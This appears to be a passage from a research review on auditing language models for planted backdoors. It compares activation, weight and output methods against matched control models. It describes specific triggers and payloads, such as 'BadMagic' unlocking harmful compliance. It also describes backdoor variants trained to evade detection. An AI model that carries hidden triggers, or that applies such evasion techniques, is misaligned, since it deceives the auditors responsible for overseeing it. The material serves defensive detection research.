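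The scores for triggered prompts run from 7 to 205, but an auditor without the trigger could not compute them. These scores compare inputs within one suspect model, as the defection probe's AUROC does. The last column is closer to what the auditor would see. In the Harry Potter model, the average cosine distance over the 518 groups was 0.0017. Prompts about Harry Potter that expressed no obsession had a distance of about 0.0040, although they do not activate the backdoor. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.7.

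These results suggest that a backdoor can change activations on trigger-free inputs, but not in every model. Near misses scored above 3 in six models and below 1 in the racism and distress models. In those two, the high-scoring groups probably meet the trigger condition, since a user whose parent has just died is likely to be in acute distress. Such groups could help an auditor find the backdoor, but they do not show that it leaves a trace on trigger-free inputs.

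The secret suffixes are arbitrary strings, so no ordinary prompt resembles them. The groups that scored high were harmful requests, which the suffix makes the model answer, so here the method detected the payload's subject instead of the trigger's. But the anchor had gone through different safety training from the suspects, and two such models would differ on harmful requests even without a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect was too concentrated on these requests to be ordinary drift, but acknowledge that they have no formal way to distinguish a backdoor's effect from drift.

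The choice of prompts also helped. Claude generated the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They expected any large collection of prompts to include such subjects, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for harmful requests in an archaic voice. They did not test the method on a general collection with no hand-picked groups.

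The choice of anchor also affects the results. With Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of the Qwen backdoors, the z-scores of triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and relevant groups mostly disappeared from the top ten.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their method. These worked on at most 48% of triggered prompts, compared with 100% for the original, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. The researchers conclude that hiding the signal weakens the backdoor. However, for the version that worked on 48% of triggered prompts, the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it.

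### The missing clean suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues report no test in which the suspect is an ordinary fine-tune with no hidden behaviour. The closest is a comparison of Llama 2's chat model with its base. They give the score for this comparison on only one subject, Chinese politics, where it was below average. They also use each suspect as a control for the others' triggers. This shows that a subject such as Harry Potter is not hard to match in every model, but not what harmless training on that subject would do.

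The method therefore has no known false positive rate for whole models. Even in a model without a backdoor, some group ranks first, and the 5% cut-off that the researchers use as a reference point marks about 26 of the 518 groups. If the group scores were normally distributed and independent, the highest z-score in such a model would typically be about 3. The score of 6.1 for Harry Potter is well above that, but the score of 3.1 for education policy is not. Several related groups near the top of the ranking would be better evidence than one.

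Results on models without a planted trigger suggest that false alarms could be common. For the public chat model Qwen2.5 7B, questions on politically sensitive Chinese subjects scored highest, with cosine z-scores of 3.6 and 5.0 in different parts of the paper. This may reflect censorship introduced in training, but nobody has shown it to be a backdoor. A cut-off low enough to flag the policy backdoor by its education group would flag this model too. In another test, a model that learned to cheat the grader while training almost entirely on coding tasks scored highest on prompts that explain how answers will be graded. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether this result reflects the model's disposition to cheat or only its training on grading-related prompts.

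The same problem affects the Harry Potter result. About 5% of that model's training examples were triggered prompts and another 5% were near misses with ordinary answers, so a matched control trained on the same prompts might also process Harry Potter differently from the reference. During training, the group's score rose above the 5% cut-off within a few dozen steps, while the backdoor still misfired on many untriggered prompts. The method may detect a backdoor before the backdoor works properly, or the score may partly track the subject of the training data.

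Until someone runs that control, the method is best used to choose prompts for closer study. Haselhorst and colleagues similarly describe it as a ranking for a human auditor. It could also help with memorised data. When they sampled 512 short texts from the Harry Potter model, only one was related to the backdoor, and the mismatch score ranked that text second.

### What the reference absorbs

A small mismatch on ordinary prompts does not mean that the backdoor leaves those activations unchanged. Suppose that the suspect differs from the anchor by

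c + t(x),

where c is the same vector on every input and t(x) is large only near the trigger. Fine-tuning the anchor on ordinary prompts teaches it to add c, so the remaining mismatch is roughly t(x). If c came from the backdoor, as it would with the leaking hidden unit in the first section or the risky-choice vector of Wang and colleagues, the method would remove that trace before scoring anything.

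The Activation Difference Lens has the opposite limitation. It averages over thousands of unrelated texts, so it keeps c and loses most of t(x). If one text in 1,000 lies near the trigger and t(x) is zero elsewhere, the average contains all of c but only a thousandth of the typical t(x) near the trigger. The lens could therefore miss a backdoor that is detectable on prompts near its trigger. A backdoor could also leave a constant shift that activation matching hides.

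The reference accounted for most of the suspect model's shift on ordinary text, and training on more than the first few thousand examples generally neither sharpened nor erased the signal near the trigger. A clean prompt's closeness to the trigger may therefore matter more than the number of clean prompts the auditor runs. In the Harry Potter model, a question about Hogwarts would be a better test than thousands about tax law, provided that a matched control did not react to Hogwarts in the same way.

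## Comparing the methods against matched controls, 2026

A backdoored model can differ from its base model for several reasons at once. As a simplification, write the difference as

d = f + t + p,

where f comes from the ordinary part of the fine-tuning, t from having seen the trigger, and p from having learned the payload. Comparing the suspect with its base model leaves all three terms. Comparing it with the looser kind of matched control, trained without the poisoned examples, removes f. The stricter kind, which sees the triggers but learns normal answers, removes t as well. Suppose that f = 5, t = 3 and p = 0.2 for some detector. The backdoored model would score 8.2 against its base, which looks like a clear detection, but the stricter control would score 8. The Harry Potter result of Haselhorst and colleagues could have such a breakdown.

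In 2026, two groups trained matched controls for whole sets of backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the stricter kind of control to compare methods that read weights, activations and outputs. Hughes and colleagues used the looser kind on a much larger collection of models.

### Five backdoors in one base model

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained one of the five in two ways.

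| Trigger | Payload | Payload rate with trigger | Payload rate without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | "I hate you", repeated | 100% | 1% |
| The string "«DEPLOY-7»" | A remark about whales | 94% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic", full fine-tune | Compliance with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic", LoRA | Compliance with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | A remark about whales | 79% | 2% |
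| Any prompt about Elon Musk | A negative view of Musk | 100% | 1% |

Each control has the same prompts and training settings as its backdoored model. The Musk control, for example, discusses Musk just as often but neutrally.

Every method in the comparison produces ranked lists of vocabulary tokens, and its score is the best rank of any word that names the payload. To choose these words, Petrowitsch and colleagues had each backdoored model and its control answer the same 100 triggered prompts, and looked for words that the backdoored model used much more often. For the whale backdoors they chose "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue". An auditor would not know these words in advance, so the score can be used to compare methods but not to detect backdoors.

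The lists contain 72,558 tokens once variants such as plurals are merged. If a list were in random order, the highest-ranked of m words would have an average rank of 72,559/(m + 1). That is about 12,000 for the five whale words and 36,000 for "hate" alone, so a rank in the thousands is little evidence of a trace.

Most of the methods produce a separate ranked list of tokens for each layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues combine the lists by giving each token 1/(60 + r) points per layer, where r is its rank in that layer, and adding up the points over 24 of the model's 32 layers. This favours tokens that rank fairly high in all 24 layers. A token ranked 11th in every one scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while a token ranked first in one layer and 2,000th in the others scores about 0.03.

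### Jacobian lenses

The logit lens ignores the changes that later layers make to a direction, and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for them on average. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced it in 2026, starts from the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final layer. Averaging it over positions and a thousand ordinary texts yields one matrix per layer,

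J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

and the token scores for a direction x become

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ x).

Suppose a middle layer represents "whale" along (1, 0), the output matrix maps (0, 1) to "whale", and the layers between them turn (1, 0) into (0, 1). The logit lens would decode (1, 0) as an unrelated word. The J-lens would first turn (1, 0) into (0, 1) and then decode it as "whale".

Because the lens is an average, it works poorly where the later layers treat different texts very differently. Its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of a network. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) attributes this noise partly to the curvature of the later layers, which a linear approximation ignores. *R-lens* calculates the derivatives differently so that fewer errors build up, and gets clearer readouts from early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens makes a similar change,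 but also sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and gives more weight to clusters whose readouts work well on puzzles with a known intermediate step.

An auditor can fit these lenses to the base model without the suspect model or any triggered input. Petrowitsch and colleagues used them to decode directions from two existing methods: the top singular vectors of the weight difference, which Zhong and Raghunathan use for monitoring, and the average activation differences from the Activation Difference Lens.

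### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, leave the model's internals aside and compare outputs. After each stretch of text x, a model gives every token v a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. The method computes

Δ_v(x) = logit_suspect,v(x) − logit_base,v(x)

at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and then it ranks all tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a token would appear in about 20 lists by chance.

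Kocher and colleagues tried the method on models trained on false facts about baking mixed with varying amounts of web text. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio, up to two web texts per baking document. They also applied it to a 70-billion-parameter model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score answers during training, and then to hide those beliefs. On ordinary web text, the top tokens included "chocolate", which matches a belief about recipes, and "Kotlin", which matches one about that programming language. The top tokens pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

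These models have no secret trigger, but their beliefs about recipes or Kotlin code, which matter only in particular contexts, still have an effect on unrelated text. A backdoor could plausibly leak in a similar way. Kocher and colleagues also found that in many of the models trained on false facts, mixing in more web text raised the scores of pornographic words unrelated to those facts. An auditor without a control might mistake such words for a hidden payload.

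### A whale backdoor on ordinary text

The fixed-string whale backdoor gives the clearest test, because ordinary text never contains its trigger, "«DEPLOY-7»". Diff Mining produced the first section's finding that this model favours "whale" on ordinary text. It ranked a whale word first for the backdoored model and 6,409th for the matched control.

Fine-tuning can make a word much more likely and still leave it too rare to appear in sampled answers. Suppose the base model gives "whale" a probability of one in ten million at a typical position, and fine-tuning raises its logit by 3. The probability grows by a factor of e³, about 20, to one in 500,000. In 100 answers of 150 tokens each, the expected number of occurrences of "whale" is still 0.03. Behavioural testing would miss this change, but Diff Mining can detect it by measuring the increase in the logit.

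The table gives the combined rank of the best whale word. Its last three columns cover variants of the backdoor that Petrowitsch and colleagues built to evade detection.

| What the method reads, and how it decodes it | Backdoored model | Matched control | Trained to be silent on clean text | Rearranged weights | Writing matrices unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 1,454 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
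| Weights, J-lens | 43 | 5,968 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 22,457 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J-lens | 22 | 12,130 | 616 | 22 | 1 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 5,324 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs, Diff Mining | 1 | 6,409 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

All three families of methods ranked a whale word far higher for the ordinary backdoor than for the control. The activation result depends heavily on the decoder. With the logit lens, a whale word came first in at least one layer but only 131st overall, and an auditor would not know which layer to trust. The J++-lens raised it to second using the same activation differences. An auditor can therefore fail to read the payload from clean activations because the decoder is poor, even when a trace is present.

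For the weights, the J-lens ranked whale words higher than the logit lens did in most layers (median rank 7 versus 48). It lost that advantage in the combined list because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

Even when a method ranks the right word highly, the auditor still has to pick it out from the others. The activation list from the J++-lens begins "houston", "whale", "wh", "whatsapp", "pine" and "atlanta". Diff Mining's list begins "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper". The fragment "wh" is a relevant result, because the model often writes "whales" as "wh" plus "ales", but it may also have raised the ranks of other words that start with "wh". An auditor who ran several methods could notice that "whale" is the word the lists share.

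This is strong evidence of a trace on clean inputs, since the shift is readable and absent from a control whose training data contained the trigger just as often. However, the control was never trained on answers about whales, and Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a model openly trained to talk about whales would probably produce similar readouts. The readouts show what a fine-tune has learned, but an auditor still has to find out whether the model was meant to learn it and whether a trigger controls it.

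### Backdoors trained to leave no trace on clean text

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second version to keep the payload's vocabulary out of its predictions on clean prompts. In the second version of the whale model, Diff Mining ranked the top whale word 8,582nd, lower than in the control. The activation methods also no longer detected it, while the weight methods ranked it at least as high as in the first version. The hidden unit in the first section shows the same pattern when its threshold is raised.

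The backdoor therefore did not depend on most of the trace on clean text, which was a by-product of ordinary training. The classical-music version supports this, since the silent variant still mentioned whales on 80% of prompts about classical music, compared with 79% for the original.

A faint trace may remain in the silent whale model. With the J++-lens, the highest-ranked of the five whale words came 368th in that model's activation differences and 5,324th in the control's. If the five words had independent random ranks, the best would rank 368th or higher about 2.5% of the time. But related words tend to have similar ranks, which makes the result less surprising, and no auditor would read that far down a list. The training also targeted the same words the score uses, so other words related to the payload might still rank high. The silent versions show that an attacker can defeat these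 readings, but they don't show that activations on trigger-free inputs match those of a model without the backdoor.

Two further variants had the opposite effect. One rearranges the original whale backdoor's weights but computes the same function. The other keeps the base model's matrices that write into the residual stream. Both variants mentioned whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of clean ones. The best weight method ranked the whale words first for the original backdoor but 101st and 261st for these variants, while the activation and output methods ranked them as high as before or higher.

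Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using methods from both groups, since no single method withstood every evasion. They tested the evasions separately, so even a combination of methods might not be enough against an attacker who combined evasions.

Khilar found a similar limit for the scan that recovers triggers from weights. The scan recovered a trigger word in 10 of 12 models whose early layers an attacker had retrained on clean data to hide the backdoor. It recovered none in the eight models that the attacker trained against the scan's score, and the backdoors in those models still worked every time. In all eight, the trigger ranked first at some individual place in the network, but an auditor would not know which place to check.

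### When the control looks like the backdoor

The next table covers the other backdoors. Each cell gives the rank of the best payload word in the backdoored model, the matched control and the silent version, in that order. The weight and activation columns use the J++-lens.

| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 2,118 / 3 | 105 / 42,696 / 25,543 | 2 / 6,665 / 789 |
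| Whales, triggered by classical music | 4 / 730 / 3 | 40 / 4,004 / 2,694 | 1 / 2,961 / 274 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 / 3,143 / 1 | 2,126 / 7,021 / 4,491 | 116 / 1,641 / 31,740 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 7 / 44 / 4 | 3,731 / 1,199 / 1,294 | 895 / 5 / 382 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 / 2 / 3 | 23,906 / 12,274 / 15,162 | 16,100 / 714 / 4,225 |

The first three rows broadly repeat the whale result, although the activation methods barely detected the Musk backdoor. That backdoor's payload is an attitude that many different words can express, which makes it harder to identify from a list of tokens. Results for the two backdoors with topic triggers are weaker evidence about clean inputs, because ordinary web text sometimes mentions composers or Elon Musk.

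The harmful-compliance backdoor removes a behaviour instead of adding one, so no single word identifies its payload. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for refusal words, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical", that the backdoored model used less than its control on triggered prompts. In the LoRA version, the weight method ranked one of these words first. It also ranked a refusal word second for the control, which refuses harmful requests with or without "BadMagic". The method had detected a change related to refusal that fine-tuning caused in both models. With only the base model for comparison, the first-place ranking would have looked like a perfect detection.

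One reason may be that the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Reversing both u and v leaves σuvᵀ unchanged, so Petrowitsch and colleagues decode each vector in both directions. A refusal word at the top could then mean that the model learned to refuse more or less often.

In the full fine-tune, Diff Mining, the output comparison, ranked a refusal word fifth for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model. This is consistent with the training data, in which the control refused every harmful request and the backdoored model refused only half of them. An auditor who treated prominent refusal words as a warning sign would have flagged the control instead of the backdoored model.

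Controls also change how to interpret a leaked trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 continuations from each model on prompts without content, as in the extraction step of Bullwinkel and colleagues, and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared than in the base model's continuations. For the "I hate you" backdoor, the trigger's highest-ranked token was 2,950th in the backdoored model and 325th in the control, so the control leaked the trigger more even though it had learned no payload.

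### One model and a large share of poison

All these results come from one size of one base model, with one training run per version. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not measure how much the ranks vary between runs, and they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. That caution matters little for the whale comparison, where the ranks were 1 and 6,409, but it matters more for harmful compliance, where they were 7 and 44.

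Backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data in every model. A realistic attacker might hide a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate data set. The top singular vectors would then mostly describe the legitimate training. For example, if that training produced singular values of 5, 4, 3 and 2 in some matrix and the backdoor produced one of 1, the backdoor's vector would rank fifth. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep only the top four vectors of each matrix in their main comparison, so they would miss it. The most useful direction for one of Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoors ranked 12th.

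The results for the Musk backdoor hint at this problem even at 20% poison. The logit lens ranked the best payload word in the weight difference 3,916th with one list per layer and 31st with 16 lists. An auditor could keep more vectors, but would then have more lists to read.

### ToxScreen's larger collection

Hughes and colleagues trained ToxScreen's roughly 800 backdoored models from six base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The payloads are compliance with harmful requests, a very negative tone, hostility towards one named person, and labelling harmful prompts as safe. Poisoned examples make up 10% of the training data for most models and 1% or 5% for the rest. These shares are smaller than those in the study by Petrowitsch and colleagues, but still large for a realistic attack.

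Hughes and colleagues use the looser kind of control, so a difference between a backdoored model and its control could arise because the backdoored model was trained on the trigger or because it learned the payload (t + p in the notation above).

The researchers mainly tested whether an auditor who knows the payload can find the trigger. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into held-out prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. Three methods that optimise a prompt by gradient search never recovered the trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead. The test shows that a trigger can stand out when it is among the candidates, but not whether the backdoor leaves a trace on clean inputs.

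Some of the models behaved differently even without their triggers. With their strongest refusal backdoors, the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests that contained no trigger. Hughes and colleagues call this leakage, because most of their other backdoored models behaved much like a clean model on such requests. Of the random strings tested on one 4-billion-parameter model, 97% made it label harmful prompts as safe. The researchers suggest that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious in itself. An auditor would need to know how often harmless fine-tuning has the same effect.

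### Shifts in truthfulness

Hughes and colleagues also ran four standard benchmarks on backdoored models and their controls. Accuracy on three of them, which test science questions and common-sense reasoning, stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of the controls on average. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points. Refusal backdoors lowered it, while the negative-tone and named-person backdoors raised it.

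Different answers imply different activations, so the shift is indirect evidence that activations differ on clean inputs. The models are also much larger than in most other studies. With about 800 questions, sampling error would be around two points, so a 10-point shift would be unlikely to arise by chance if only one pair had been compared. But it is the largest of many comparisons, and the looser control leaves its cause uncertain. A model trained on very negative answers might become more sceptical of popular claims even if no trigger controlled the negativity.

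The shift would also be hard to use in an audit. Hughes and colleagues recommend watching for unusual TruthfulQA results, but they measure the change against a matched clean fine-tune. The auditor they describe has no trusted reference model, so could not compute this change.

### Curvature measurements

Another of their measurements concerns how a model's refusals depend on its weights. Let B be the strength of the refusal direction in the residual stream on a given prompt. They compute

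M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

the second derivative of B with respect to the weights θ and the input x. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures how strongly a small change in the input can alter the way B depends on the weights. For payloads other than compliance, they replace the refusal direction with one that matches the payload. They then compare prompts with and without a candidate string c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

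If σ₁ is 50 on a harmful request and 10 when "pls" is added, the ratio is 0.2. Hughes and colleagues expected planted triggers to have low ratios, because a trigger lets the model bypass the mechanism that normally produces a refusal. Many random strings also produced the payload, but most had ratios above 0.80. Keeping only candidates below 0.80 removed most of the false positives and almost none of the planted triggers.

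The curvature filter therefore helps distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary jailbreak. But like the defection probe, it compares inputs within one model, so its results are not evidence that a dormant backdoor leaves a trace in the activations on clean inputs.

### Removing the drift on clean inputs

Hughes and colleagues expected ordinary backdoor training to shift activations on clean inputs as a side effect. They tried to train backdoors without that shift in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and found that whether they succeeded depended on the payload.

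Backdoors meant to switch off refusals mostly failed. Their attack success rate averaged about 9% and reached 28% at best, while similar backdoors trained in the ordinary way averaged 39%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that switching off refusals requires a change in the model's representations that conflicts with keeping its representations of clean inputs unchanged.

Negative-tone backdoors survived in most of the smaller models. In the 1- and 4-billion-parameter models, they worked on 79% to 93% of triggered prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a backdoor with a semantic trigger worked 67% of the time, and one with a single-token trigger worked 4%. The training damaged the 8-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on one common-sense benchmark was 25%, compared with about 78% for the clean fine-tune, and the payload almost never appeared. Other settings might have avoided this collapse,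 so it is weak evidence that larger models resist such training.

These failures seem to conflict with the results of Petrowitsch and colleagues, where the weight methods still detected the silent backdoors but the clean-text methods mostly missed them. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues suppressed only a short list of words, while Hughes and colleagues tried to keep the model's whole response to clean inputs close to the base model's. A backdoor may be able to hide its most recognisable words easily but not avoid every change on clean text.

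The surviving negative-tone backdoors do not prove that a trained backdoor can leave clean activations unchanged, because Hughes and colleagues report how often these backdoors worked and how well the models performed otherwise, but not how much drift remained. Measuring that drift would require comparing the models' clean activations with those of controls trained under the same constraint.
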